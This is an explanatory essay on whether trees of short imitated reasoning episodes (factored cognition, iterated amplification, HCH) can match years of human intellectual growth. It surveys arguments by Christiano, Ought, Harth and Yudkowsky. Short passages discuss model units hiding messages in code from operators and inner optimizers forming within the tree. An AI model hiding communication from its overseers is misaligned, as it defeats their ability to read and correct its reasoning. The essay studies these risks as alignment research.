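# Can short imitated reasoning episodes reproduce years of human intellectual development?

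## The proposal to build long thinking out of short episodes

Several proposals for building capable and safe AI systems begin by recording a person's thinking in many episodes of a few minutes each. A developer trains a model to imitate these episodes, then has very many copies of the model work together on problems that would take one person years. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, developed the best-known of these proposals between 2016 and 2020. All the proposals assume that short episodes of thinking, suitably arranged, can accomplish what a long period of thinking would.

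Can a crowd of people do what one person does in ten years of study if each of them works on a problem for fifteen minutes, then leaves for good and hands on only written notes? The same question applies to a set of models that imitate them. The reason for doubt is that ten years of study give a person more than notes. An experienced physicist may look at a page of equations and see at once which line is odd, while a student sees nothing wrong, even with the physicist's notes. The physicist has gone through what this report calls slow change, a change over weeks to years in what a person notices, understands and can do in a subject, held in the brain and not in notes.

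### From one person to a tree of copies

*Factored Cognition* opens with the thought experiment around which Ought, a research non-profit, built its work. The thought experiment concerns the questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes at a computer. There are many, since the person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations. Ought's example of a question outside that range is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between the two basic classes of particle, and it breaks spontaneously when the laws have the symmetry but the state of lowest energy does not. Someone new to the subject probably cannot learn enough in fifteen minutes to answer well.

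Suppose this person has 100 assistants. Each is a copy of the person, with the same ability, motivation and fifteen minutes, but works so fast that the person gets an answer as soon as they delegate a task. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on. Ought asks what abilities such a structure could have, and which tasks it still couldn't do.

Each fifteen-minute stretch is an episode, meaning a bounded run of reasoning that lasts anywhere from minutes to a day. When an episode ends, the reasoner's inner state disappears and only the external record remains, which is everything written down as notes, code, data or messages. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks that people can do with little or no knowledge of the whole.

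On the physics question, the person at the top might begin by asking one assistant what supersymmetry is, another what a field theory is, and a third what it means for a symmetry to break. Each answer will contain more unfamiliar words, which other assistants can look into. At the end, the person has up to a hundred short answers and must write something true about a theory that no one involved understood fifteen minutes earlier.

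No employer can hire a million copies of one person, so the proposals use models instead. Imitation learning trains a model to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. The model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A language model also has a context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, which sets a natural limit on the length of its episodes. With fixed weights, it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use, as people do.

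*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how to train such a model. A human receives a question and, instead of answering it alone, writes a subquestion for a copy of the model to answer. The human reads that answer, writes another subquestion, and continues for a fixed number of subquestions before writing the final answer. This process is called amplification, which makes a stronger reasoner by letting one reasoner delegate to many copies of itself or of a model. The developer then trains the model to predict the final answer directly from the original question, without the steps in between. This is called distillation, which trains a single fast model to reproduce the output of an amplified group. Iterated amplification alternates the two, so that each round starts from a stronger model.

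The team that X learns to imitate grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. X begins by answering at random, so H gets no useful help in the first round, and X learns to answer as one person would. In the second round H has k such helpers, and X learns to answer as a team of 1 + k people would. In the third round the team has 1 + k + k² members. If X copied perfectly in every round, then after n rounds one quick call to X would give the answer of a team of 1 + k + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people, even though no such team had ever been assembled.

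H need not be present for all of this, because Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers. Only these small steps have to come from a person. In their experiments, learning these steps took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the whole task from correct answers took tens of millions. Amplification solved all five tasks they tried, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question.

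The experiments used toy tasks, though, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. One task was to apply a shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times, and another was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. Such problems can be split exactly into smaller ones. For example, applying a shuffle 64 times is the same as applying it 32 times and then 32 times more. Solving them this way requires no new understanding. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. When Christiano and Amodei announced the method for OpenAI, they described their exploration of it as preliminary.

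HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of the procedure, in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the point at which amplifying the model no longer changes its answers. Reaching that point would take infinite data, model size and training time, so nobody will build it, but alignment researchers use it to ask what the method could do at best. According to Hubinger, that depends on whether people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. If hard intellectual work needs flashes of insight that a tree of people consulting one another cannot replicate, the method falls short however well the training goes.

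A distilled model need not reason the way the tree did, because training keeps only the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the model may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together. A limit on the tree's step-by-step reasoning therefore does not necessarily apply to the trained model's reasoning.

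### Why the episodes are short

The simplest reason to use short episodes is their price. Vaniver (2019), in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, estimated that ten minutes of a person's time costs a few dollars. A developer can buy many such samples and let the learning algorithm find how intelligence works. Ten thousand of them take about 1,670 hours, less than one working year, while ten thousand samples of a person studying for ten years would take 100,000 years of people's time. Most of what happened in those years would also leave no written record for a model to imitate.

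Short tasks are also easier to check. Ought wanted to turn thinking into training data, and the only concrete way it knew was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise with systems that people judge only by final results. A supervisor can read a fifteen-minute step and check whether the reasoning is sound, but has little except the results by which to judge a decade of someone's thought.

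In 2019, people disagreed about whether the time limit also adds safety. Vaniver had at first taken it for a security measure. A reasoner with no time limit might develop an inner optimizer, a process that searches for ways to reach some goal other than the intended one. Stopping the reasoner often and forcing everything through text seemed to leave less room for that. By then, however, Vaniver had concluded that the real aim was closer to honesty. Each unit works only on the question it is given, and the units exchange messages only in plain English that an operator can read. Units could still hide messages in code, but training discourages this because the people the model imitates would not decode them.

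Vaniver thought that even honest units could combine in a dangerous way. When a reader asked how an inner optimizer could arise among the units unless a unit higher in the hierarchy had started it, Vaniver answered that a higher unit would start it. A tree of people might carry out a search, or it might search over ways of searching. The second kind of tree could be more capable, because it can improve itself, but also harder to keep safe. A tree whose members apply only the methods they arrived with is fairly easy to trust, but it never gets better at thinking. Once it starts to develop new methods, as a person does over years, short, readable episodes are a much weaker guarantee that it can be trusted.

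A thought experiment helps to separate cost from safety. Suppose a model gives the answer a person would give after ten minutes' thought, and a dial can extend the ten minutes to 1,000 days, with cost rising in proportion. If the long answers were faithful to what the person would say, nobody would need a tree of short episodes to get more ability out of the model. The only remaining reason to use a tree would be that people can read what passes through it. But a developer with only ten-minute samples has poor evidence of what a person's thinking is like on day 900. Extrapolation can work when the same steps repeat, as when a model that learned multiplication on small numbers handles large ones, but a curve fitted to a few measurements usually goes wrong outside their range. So the dial works only if the thousandth day of thought consists of the same steps as the first ten minutes, which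 someone who believes in slow change will deny.

### How much thinking a tree contains

With 100 helpers per person, fifteen minutes per episode and working years of 2,000 hours, the totals are as follows.

| Levels of delegation | Episodes | Hours of thought | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 25 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10,101 | 2,525 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 252,500 | 126 |

The three-level figure comes from 1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ episodes of 15 minutes each. The tree has to match ten years of full-time study, or 20,000 hours, and it contains more than twelve times that much thinking. A fourth level would raise the total to over 12,000 years, so total thinking time is not the constraint.

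The tree also does not have to do everything at once. Because assistants reply immediately, a person can use the first answer to word the second question, and work can build on earlier work as it does in a single mind. But when one person goes on thinking, the whole state of the brain carries over from one quarter of an hour to the next, whereas episodes pass on only text that people have to write and read.

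The results of the million episodes below have to reach the person at the top through this narrow channel. A person who uses all 100 assistants in fifteen minutes has nine seconds to write each question and read the reply. Even a person who spent the whole time reading, at 250 words a minute, would get through only 3,750 words, roughly the length of a magazine article.

Vaniver argued that skilfully chained episodes can do anything people do over a long time, but only given the "large assumption" that someone can write down the relevant state of mind and divide the problem in the right way. Vaniver also suggested that big thoughts may need big contexts. If no answer can be longer than a person could write in ten minutes, no episode will produce a 300-page report of detailed instructions. Lower units can each write a section and a higher unit can combine them, but then nobody has read the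 whole report, and bad work can pass to higher units without anyone catching it.

The tree structure also causes problems. A car designer works on one part, learns something about what another part requires, and goes back to change the first. In a strict tree, units on different branches cannot communicate, so they repeat each other's work and miss each other's discoveries. A shared notebook would help, but it would introduce side effects that an operator could no longer follow from question to answer. Vaniver nevertheless believed that experiments could settle the worry about big contexts, and Ought later ran some with human participants. Christiano also formalized the question of what such a process can attain, which he called reachability.

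### Three meanings of "reproduce"

People who ask whether short episodes can reproduce years of intellectual development may mean any of three achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A system might give the answers that an expert already gives, in which case the slow change took place in the expert. Hubinger points out that the method has to work only for the sort of person whose reasoning developers would actually collect, and that person can be highly trained. A physicist who reasons for fifteen minutes draws on twenty years of learning, and a model that imitates the reasoning acquires whatever part of that learning shows in the work. Textbooks contain a good deal more of what physicists know. A system could use this existing knowledge to deal with the supersymmetry question without developing any understanding that physicists lack. Comparing its answers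 with an expert's would test whether it has gone beyond what experts understand.

A system might instead reach results that would have taken a person years, such as a new proof or theory. Christiano and colleagues had such results in mind when they listed advancing the scientific frontier among the tasks for which developers have no good training signal. No expert has an answer for the system to copy, but the system doesn't have to work as a person would. A tree might find a proof through a search too long and dull for any human to sit through, and the proof would be just as valid. The test here is the quality of the result, judged against the time people have needed for comparable ones.

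The most demanding possibility is that the system grows in understanding as a person would. After working on supersymmetry, it would find the next problem in the field easier and notice things it would have missed before. A test could remove its notes and give it a new problem with the same time limit as before. A tree of identical copies would fail this test because every episode begins with the same person in the same state. If the copies keep the notes, the result depends on how much a newcomer can come to understand by reading them. A further round of training would also change the weights, so later copies would start from a different state.

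Intellectual growth does not guarantee results, since a mathematician's understanding can deepen for ten years without leading to a notable proof. Nor is growth obviously necessary for results. The proposals for training and overseeing AI mainly require results and the ability to judge other systems' results, so the absence of growth is a serious defect for them only if some results can't be reached without it.

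## The case that short episodes are enough

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, described what it would take for a tree of short episodes to reach a given level of ability. His definitions concern results, so they leave open whether anyone in the tree goes through what a student goes through in ten years.

### Reachability

Christiano treats an AI system as a policy, a rule that determines what the system does next from what it observes. If A is a policy for answering questions, its amplification A⁺ gives whatever answer people can produce within a time limit using A and any other tools. A might take one second per question, while A⁺ takes a day. A⁺ has to be better than A, but it may use far more resources.

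In his example, someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A can't answer on its own. The person working with A asks how to measure solubility, and A replies that it is done by finding how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Two more questions get the figures: 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar per litre. The person compares them and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. A already had every fact used in that answer, and the person chose the questions and did the division.

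One round of this achieves little, so Christiano asks what a chain of rounds could achieve. He writes B ⪰ C when people would be at least as happy with policy B as with policy C in any situation they think might arise. C is reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. Intermediate policies must be efficient to run, such as neural networks of a certain size. In the solubility case, a developer might train B to compare any two substances in one step. A person with B could rank twenty substances in an afternoon, and a policy trained on such rankings could help someone else choose a solvent.

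Each policy in the chain may be weaker than the amplification before it, and usually will be, because A⁺ takes a day and its successor has to answer in about a second. A reader of Christiano's essay noticed that a weaker policy sometimes amplifies better than a stronger one, so a developer can know that a chain exists without knowing how to find it.

Ideally, the chain could start from a policy that never gives an answer, which Christiano writes as ∅. He writes H for a person together with every tool except A. Amplifying ∅ gives ∅⁺, a simple arrangement of H. Amplifying again gives an arrangement of H and ∅⁺, which still consists only of H, and each further round produces a larger arrangement of the same kind. Under mild technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed point, Ω, which closely resembles HCH and which further amplification doesn't change. If Ω can't do a task, no number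 of rounds will produce a policy that can. Christiano calls such a barrier an obstruction. So unless training adds something of its own, the system's abilities are limited by what a person can do in one episode and by how the episodes fit together.

### From a hint to a shared memory

Christiano sketched several ways to combine short episodes. The simplest uses two copies of A. One reads the question and writes a hint, and the other, the leader, reads both and answers. The pair has twice as long to think as a single copy, and it doesn't seem hard to write a hint that is better than nothing. In a richer version, the leader can create more copies, ask them questions and ask the same copy follow-ups. Recursion then lets every copy do the same, which turns the pair into a tree of copies.

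Christiano introduces pointers along with recursion. A message can contain a reference to another agent as well as words, and the recipient can question that agent directly. The fullest scheme adds a large external memory. The leader receives only the question's address in that memory, and any agent can run a program on the memory's contents or send another agent an address instead of the data stored there.

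Presenting Ought's work in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller explained that pointers let a short message refer to a long text. A person can ask why the protagonist of a certain book crashed the car without including the whole book in the question, and a short reply can point to a long essay. This partly answers the worry about the narrow channel between episodes, because a person with fifteen minutes can pass on a whole library, although they can still read only a few thousand words of it.

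Copying is more directly relevant to slow change. Christiano lets a leader that has built up useful context duplicate itself. If a copy limited to one hour has spent forty minutes working to understand a problem, a hundred duplicates could each start from that state and try a different idea in the remaining twenty minutes. The first copy's understanding can therefore spread without anyone writing it down, though no copy can work past the one-hour limit.

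According to Stuhlmüller, such a system could compute anything a computer can. People in short episodes can multiply long numbers by multiplying short ones, or add up a list by taking one item and passing on the rest, and in the same way they can carry out the instructions of any program. If the system can't solve a problem, the reason must be that it can't "come up with the program by composing short-term tasks". But a clerk who moves symbols according to rules can run a program for quantum chemistry without learning any chemistry, so the ability to run every program is a weaker assurance than it may sound. The system would still have to find the right program, which is the hard part.

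Ought's answer was to give that job to the tree as well. The person at the top first asks what approach to take to the problem, receives a pointer to an approach, and then asks what results from carrying it out. A larger budget for the first question can change the approach completely. The tree can also work on how to look for approaches. In its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), Ought applies the idea even to choosing which task a given participant should see next, and expects such reasoning about reasoning to be critical to both the "promise and challenge" of factored cognition. Ought later used the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task. A tree that could write good recipes for unfamiliar subjects would have much of what a newcomer lacks.

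### Proofs and written records

Mathematics offers the best precedent. Christiano wrote that a proof "relates hard problems to long sequences of simple steps", and he hoped that other kinds of good reasoning might have a similar structure. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, worked through a linear algebra textbook exercise about an operator T on seven-dimensional space. The student has to show that T² + T + I, where I is the operator that leaves every vector unchanged, is never nilpotent, which means that applying it repeatedly never turns every vector into zero.

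Because the dimension, seven, is odd, there is by a theorem a non-zero vector v such that Tv = λv for some real number λ. Then (T² + T + I)v = αv, where α = λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which is positive. Applying T² + T + I to v k times gives αᵏv, which is never zero. Harth splits this argument into seven claims, and only two of them require someone to explain the specialist terms. A person who has never heard of a vector space can confirm with school algebra that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, and can look up the theorem about odd dimensions without knowing why it holds.

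So a group can establish a result that no member understands as a whole. But someone had already found the proof before Harth divided it up, and he denies that the example shows how people working in short episodes could find one. The example fits overseeing AI better than making discoveries. Harth was therefore more hopeful about debate, a related proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who only has to check the disputed step. He gave debate about an 80 per cent chance of having no fundamental problem.

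Written records might let short episodes use knowledge that none of them has time to learn, much as a written proof lets them check a result one step at a time. Stuhlmüller considered a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader would usually reach after solving many easier ones. He suggested that a tree might begin by translating the relevant pages into large linked structures that spell out the meaning of each statement. Later episodes could then ask whether one statement implies another without anyone having read the book. He compared this to the AI research of earlier decades, which tried to write knowledge out as explicit rules and failed. He thought Ought had an advantage because it could use absurdly laborious procedures, which a trained model would eventually replace. He also said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to do it.

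Harth gives a reason to think that a record could be compact. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour has many half-formed ideas that no short message can convey, but someone who examines a single bishop move may need only three words to report that it is terrible. Harth considers a subproblem good if its result can be reported briefly. Three teams can write a 900,000-line program almost as if they were writing three separate programs, if each team needs only a brief specification of what the others' parts do. He suspects that much of human learning works the same way, and that a subject seems complicated until the learner finds a representation in which each level hides the detail below it.

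If mature understanding is compact, experts should be able to pass it on in a short message, though the message may be enough only for a reader who can work out what it implies. Newton's second law takes only a few symbols to write, but a beginner who has copied them down still can't set up the equations for a spinning top.

### Good enough answers

Christiano doesn't think a tree has to match unlimited thought. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubted the scheme, he agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face.

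Yudkowsky's comparison was with a Go-playing network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point, and has no external check on whether it is still improving. To answer this, Christiano has to assume two things. The first is that human judgement, given enough time, keeps improving until it is good enough. Many people who believe in slow change would accept this, because they think judgement improves slowly. The second is that people who each have only a day reach the same level of judgement. Christiano attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to different views of how far cognitive work can be split up, and proposed to settle it by experiment.

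Learning what a person values may take more than a day with them, and perhaps years of their own reflection, so a system built from one-day episodes may never learn it. Christiano thinks such a system could still understand that people want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want to fall behind their competitors. It could act on these simple points and leave the rest until people had worked it out. The same reasoning applies wherever a rough version of an expert's knowledge is good enough to act on safely.

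The tree doesn't have to resemble a human life either. Defenders often compare HCH to one person thinking for a very long time, using a house search as an example. One buyer with years to spare could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities, or many copies could each look at one feature of one neighbourhood and pass their verdicts up the tree. When pressed on the comparison, some defenders have called it an aid to intuition and said that safety requires only that a large team of non-experts be as capable as an expert.

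The rivals that matter most to Christiano are other AI systems. *Towards formalizing universality*, in which he tries to define the standard, asks whether a question-answering system A is better informed than any computation C that is only slightly less powerful than A. He defines this from an observer's point of view. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what the two believe,

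𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

An observer who hears that A estimates X at 10 and C estimates it at 20 will expect X to be about 10, and would still trust A's estimate over C's after learning any simple fact about their beliefs.

HCH might meet the standard even where no member begins with the relevant knowledge. Suppose a search through many programs finds one that answers past questions correctly by reasoning from certain axioms, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. People in the tree can follow each deduction and calculate how well the axioms would have predicted the past data. If the axioms fit well, probability theory supports believing them, and people in the tree can then use them to answer new questions. They would have learned something about Bob from written evidence through a series of short steps.

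The example is convenient because the program's knowledge already consists of sentences. For a program that simulates a room atom by atom, the tree would have to search for hypotheses that connect the atoms to facts about the people in the room. Competing with AI also makes the task harder in one respect. A rival trained on vast amounts of data may have acquired something much like an expert's eye, and *Towards formalizing universality* requires the tree to grasp everything that the rival's successful rules of thumb imply. When Christiano introduced HCH in 2016, his intuition was that a version built from predictions of what a person would say probably couldn't match the full ability of the model making the predictions. He thought that a version trained by reinforcement to get high ratings from the person probably could.

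### A hundred years of subproblems

Harth compares H, who sits at the top of an HCH tree and has one hour, with D, who thinks alone for a hundred years. Most people would expect more of D, and Harth asks what D does that H doesn't.

H can't be the only one who breaks problems up. Harth asks his readers to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads and write down every thought. They usually write 10 × 17 = 170, then 2 × 17 = 34, then 170 + 34 = 204. The mind can't produce the answer at once, so it produces an easier problem that it can solve at once. We choose a present for a friend in much the same way, by asking ourselves about her hobbies and what she has complained about lately. On this view, D spends her century posing and solving subproblems, as H does in her hour. If long thought already consists of small steps, a defender of factored cognition can ask why one person has to take them all.

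Harth himself finds two differences that favour D. She can alternate between asking and solving millions of times, while H can do so only as often as an hour allows. D also keeps what she has worked out, whereas H receives earlier results from others as text. To show why alternation matters, Harth supposes that each answer increases a thinker's understanding by a fixed fraction, c, of what the thinker already understands. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ.

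If c is 0.05, for example, and H works through 100 questions in her hour, her understanding grows by a factor of about 130. D spends only seconds on each question, and Harth supposes that she gains a thousandth as much from it as H does. D then needs nearly 98,000 questions to match H. At ten seconds each, that takes 271 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work, which is well within the century she has.

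Whether the tree shares in this growth depends on how much of the understanding can be written down. If H can write down all of it, the next person starts from 130 instead of 1, and a relay of short-lived people compounds much as D does, minus the time they spend reading. If part of it lies in what D has learned to notice, each newcomer starts below D's level, however good the notes are. Several of Harth's examples favour the relay. A chess player who has studied many lines realises that her opponent's bishop is the key to them all, and a student trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes sees that it is enough to construct one more prime from any finite set. Each discovery can be written in a sentence. But these gains come from minutes or hours of thought, and D's advantage after years depends more on what she can see in a single step.

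### Intuition as a stock of primitives

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, used the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan to illustrate the worry about flashes of insight. Ramanujan could hear a hard problem, ask himself what form the answer should take, and just know the answer.

Harth replies that everyone's thinking consists of such flashes. A person who catches a ball has no access to the calculation of where it will land. Someone who knows that 8 × 5 is 40 can't observe how they retrieve the answer. A mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true, find a short proof two minutes later, and from then on cite the proof, although it didn't produce the feeling. Harth concludes that people speak of intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards, not because it came from a separate way of thinking. He calls the steps that a mind takes at once its primitives. Ramanujan's were unusually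 powerful, but he couldn't inspect them any more than other people can inspect theirs.

This removes one objection to factored cognition, because the people in a tree needn't explain their intuitions to use them. But the tree can't easily add to its members' stock of primitives. Harth thinks that people mostly build primitives from talent and a great many examples, and even if the popular figure of 10,000 hours is wrong, anything near it is far longer than an episode. So the lone thinker's series of subproblems does depend on changes in her mind, at least where she learns to do in one step what used to take her many.

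A defender can answer that the tree may still be able to take the many steps a novice needs. Someone who doesn't know 12 × 17 by heart can work it out in three steps. If ten such skills build on one another, and a novice needs three steps in place of each, one expert step becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, novice steps. A tree with three levels of delegation has a million episodes, which is enough for that. The reply works for any skill that someone can spell out as a procedure, but not for other skills.

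### How small a step can be

All these arguments assume that the smallest useful step fits inside an episode. If it does, more levels and more copies can make up for almost anything else. But if a problem takes two days to understand well enough to ask a useful question, a million one-day episodes may make no progress on it. Harth's version of the condition is that finding the next useful subproblem must never be harder than some fixed limit, whatever the subject. He doubts that this holds, because people who get stuck want another angle on the problem, not the solution to a part they have already identified.

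Safety is a reason to make the steps smaller. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano wants to restrict what each person sees, because arbitrary complicated material could lead people to behave badly. But the restriction would also cut off some of the knowledge and know-how that people use only when they have a great deal in front of them. He hopes for a range of inputs that is small enough to be safe and still rich enough for general reasoning, but doesn't claim to have found one. Stuhlmüller expected the right amount of information per episode to be at least slightly more than the sentence or two in most of his examples, and left the choice to experiments.

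Both men acknowledged that much remained open. Christiano wrote in 2016 that people might already have good enough solutions to capability amplification, or that amplification might restate the whole problem of making AI behave well. Stuhlmüller listed among Ought's main open questions whether factored cognition can recover what a single person achieves over time "for essentially all important tasks". He proposed to test factored cognition where it seemed most likely to fail, on textbook problems, on judgements about evidence that people find hard to put into words, and on puzzles that a person gives up on at night and suddenly solves in the shower the next morning.

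Harth gave 85 per cent odds that Ought wouldn't be able to solve the equivalent of a textbook's hardest exercise using people new to the subject who had at most thirty minutes each. A defender who discussed the forecast with him didn't expect success either, at least with only a few people and no extra tricks such as reusing earlier answers or automating how problems are split. On that view, the full scheme could work even if no experiment with human participants ever showed it, so a failed experiment would be weaker evidence against the scheme than a success would be for it.

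## The case that slow change cannot be divided up

Critics of amplification doubt that the smallest useful step always fits inside an episode. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this doubt into a specific challenge in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano replied in notes between its paragraphs.

### Algebra in a day

The challenge is to explain how a system made of copies of a clever agent, each running for at most one day, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. The agent starts out knowing only arithmetic with particular numbers, and by the end of the day it can understand algebra.

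The method calculates how far to move a network's weights in each direction from the slope of the network's error and the rate at which that slope changes. The table of those rates, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so the method never computes the whole table. It gets the few combinations it needs by nudging the weights and measuring the slope again.

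Yudkowsky wanted an example with no simple metaphor behind it. We can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of nothing similar that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design. He thought that even if a good metaphor exists, someone who doesn't understand calculus is very unlikely to invent it.

The arithmetic behind the nudge is easy, but it is much harder to see why anyone would want to know how fast the slope is changing. The curve x³ has slope 3x², which is 12 at x = 2 and 12.1203 at x = 2.01. Dividing the difference, 0.1203, by 0.01 gives about 12, the rate at which the slope is changing. An agent who learned algebra in the morning could check this in the afternoon if given the formula for the slope.

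*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (Martens, 2010) adapts a technique that optimization researchers had studied for decades. Martens wanted it because training that follows the slope alone makes very slow progress along the floor of a long, narrow valley. A defender of short episodes could point out that he described the technique's core as two simple ideas. But ready-made versions didn't work on neural networks, and he had to make many changes. For instance, he replaced the Hessian with an approximation, which consistently gave better results even where his main theoretical reason for using it didn't apply. A tree of short episodes could run trials like these one at a time, but it is less clear how a newcomer with only a day to work would know which trials were worth running.

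Yudkowsky saw two ways for the system to succeed. Some agent could come to understand calculus, but the one-day limit prevents that. Or the agents could carry out a procedure that none of them understands. He compared such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer. Somebody still has to supply the program. He wasn't even sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

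Yudkowsky was as worried about safety as about ability. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. If someone asks what he would like for dinner, the rules determine his answer, regardless of his own tastes. Yudkowsky argued that well-meaning agents likewise can't make a procedure serve good ends if they follow it without understanding it. Christiano had once described the system to him as people who live for a single day and route calls between phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts to make a good whole. He argued that systems go wrong because specific optimization pressures push them to, and he hoped to combine the agents without introducing such pressures.

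On ability, the experiments Christiano proposed couldn't use Yudkowsky's example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Christiano replied to the point about calculus by saying that people can write down a formal theory and divide it among many workers. He thought intuition mostly helps people reach quickly the conclusions they could reach slowly with the formal theory. This is a good answer for anyone who already has calculus, but Yudkowsky's agents start without it.

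In the comments, Christiano also forecast a good chance that people with moderate training could break up a task like Yudkowsky's without acting as "human transistors", parts that switch on cue and understand nothing. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he thought they hadn't materialised. Work on easier questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again after another year and, if things didn't look much better, to count that as further evidence against him.

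### Scientists with short lives

One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* doubted that anyone could safely decompose a problem that would take a scientist of John von Neumann's ability a year. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist who thought for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, but didn't believe that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match a single scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors. This doubt wasn't about the total amount of thinking, since ten million ten-minute episodes contain more than 800 working years of thought.

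The problem was the time needed to catch up on earlier scientists' work. If that takes a newcomer a day or two, someone with a week still has several days for new work, while someone with ten minutes has no time for it. The commenter illustrated this with Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), about a guild of alchemists whose project takes longer than a human lifetime.

The guild's difficulty is easiest to see in a simple case that one of the alchemists describes. Each scholar lives for 70 years, learns ten times as fast as earlier scholars made their discoveries, and must master everything already known before adding to it. If Kₙ is the number of years of research that exist when the nth scholar dies, the next one spends Kₙ/10 years reading and has 70 − Kₙ/10 years left for research. So

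Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ + 70 − Kₙ/10 = 0.9Kₙ + 70.

The accumulated research totals 70 years after the first scholar, 133 after the second and about 190 after the third (the story has 200 because of a subtraction error). After n scholars the total is Kₙ = 700(1 − 0.9ⁿ) years, which approaches 700 without reaching it. The fiftieth scholar finishes reading with five months to live, and the hundredth with about a day.

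If people learn r times as fast as they discover, a line of people who each live for a time L can accumulate at most rL of research, however many people are in the line. With r = 10, people who live for a week can accumulate at most ten weeks of research, and people who live for fifteen minutes can accumulate at most two and a half hours.

Alexander's characters discuss ways around the ceiling. An editor who does no research could rewrite the books so that students learn twenty times as fast as the discoverers worked, which would raise the ceiling to 1,400 years. But editors can only rewrite what they understand, so their lifespans limit progress too. The narrator objects that real architects can divide the work, with one working on walls while another works on windows, and that an architect can discover something without having mastered the whole field. A flying buttress may take a century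 to invent and only weeks to learn, which makes r more than a thousand.

Christiano's reply to the commenter also considered dividing knowledge among people. Suppose a theory holds that reality is the one thing that satisfies constraints A and B. One person could be responsible for A and another for B, while a third reasons about "the theory that combines them" without knowing the details of either. He asked what one person can do with knowledge that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge divided among its members.

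Another participant answered by comparing the simplex algorithm with the search for a new scientific idea. The algorithm, a standard way to find the best solution under linear constraints, keeps everything it needs for the next step in a single table, so workers could each do one step and pass the table on. Someone searching for a new scientific idea has a much "wider" state, which includes where the search has been, how earlier attempts looked and which directions seem promising. A successor might spend a whole week digesting this and then run out of time, like the alchemists. Christiano said that he hoped to spread the state over many agents, agreed that nobody yet knew whether this would work, and asked for examples from modern science of understanding that couldn't be distributed this way.

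He was less worried about branches of the tree that need each other's discoveries, because one branch can rerun the whole of the other inside itself. This would be absurdly wasteful in an office, but in iterated amplification the trained model stands in for almost all of the tree, so the repeated work doesn't have to be carried out.

### A textbook without an author

Two years before this exchange, Christiano had set himself a problem much like Yudkowsky's. People who live for one day and have never seen calculus have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. There may be no sequence of lessons that could teach such a person the theory within a day. If there isn't, the members of the system have to explain the theory correctly even though none of them understands it.

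Someone has to judge whether the sentence "A freely falling body follows the straightest path that curved spacetime allows" is true, whether a reader of chapter three can follow it, and whether it will lead that reader to a wrong idea in chapter seven. A person who knows no physics could check the grammar, and others could check each line of a calculation against a rule. But the judgement about chapter seven seems to need someone who understands the theory and can imagine not understanding it. Christiano said the whole task "sounds like a hard problem".

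A group with a library could copy an explanation from a textbook, but the task is hard when the system must produce the explanation itself. Christiano thought the most interesting barrier to amplification with human participants was concepts slightly too complicated for any one participant to understand. He said the usual ways of organising collaboration hardly address this barrier. In an ordinary company, somebody understands each difficult idea, and the company only has to involve that person when the idea is needed.

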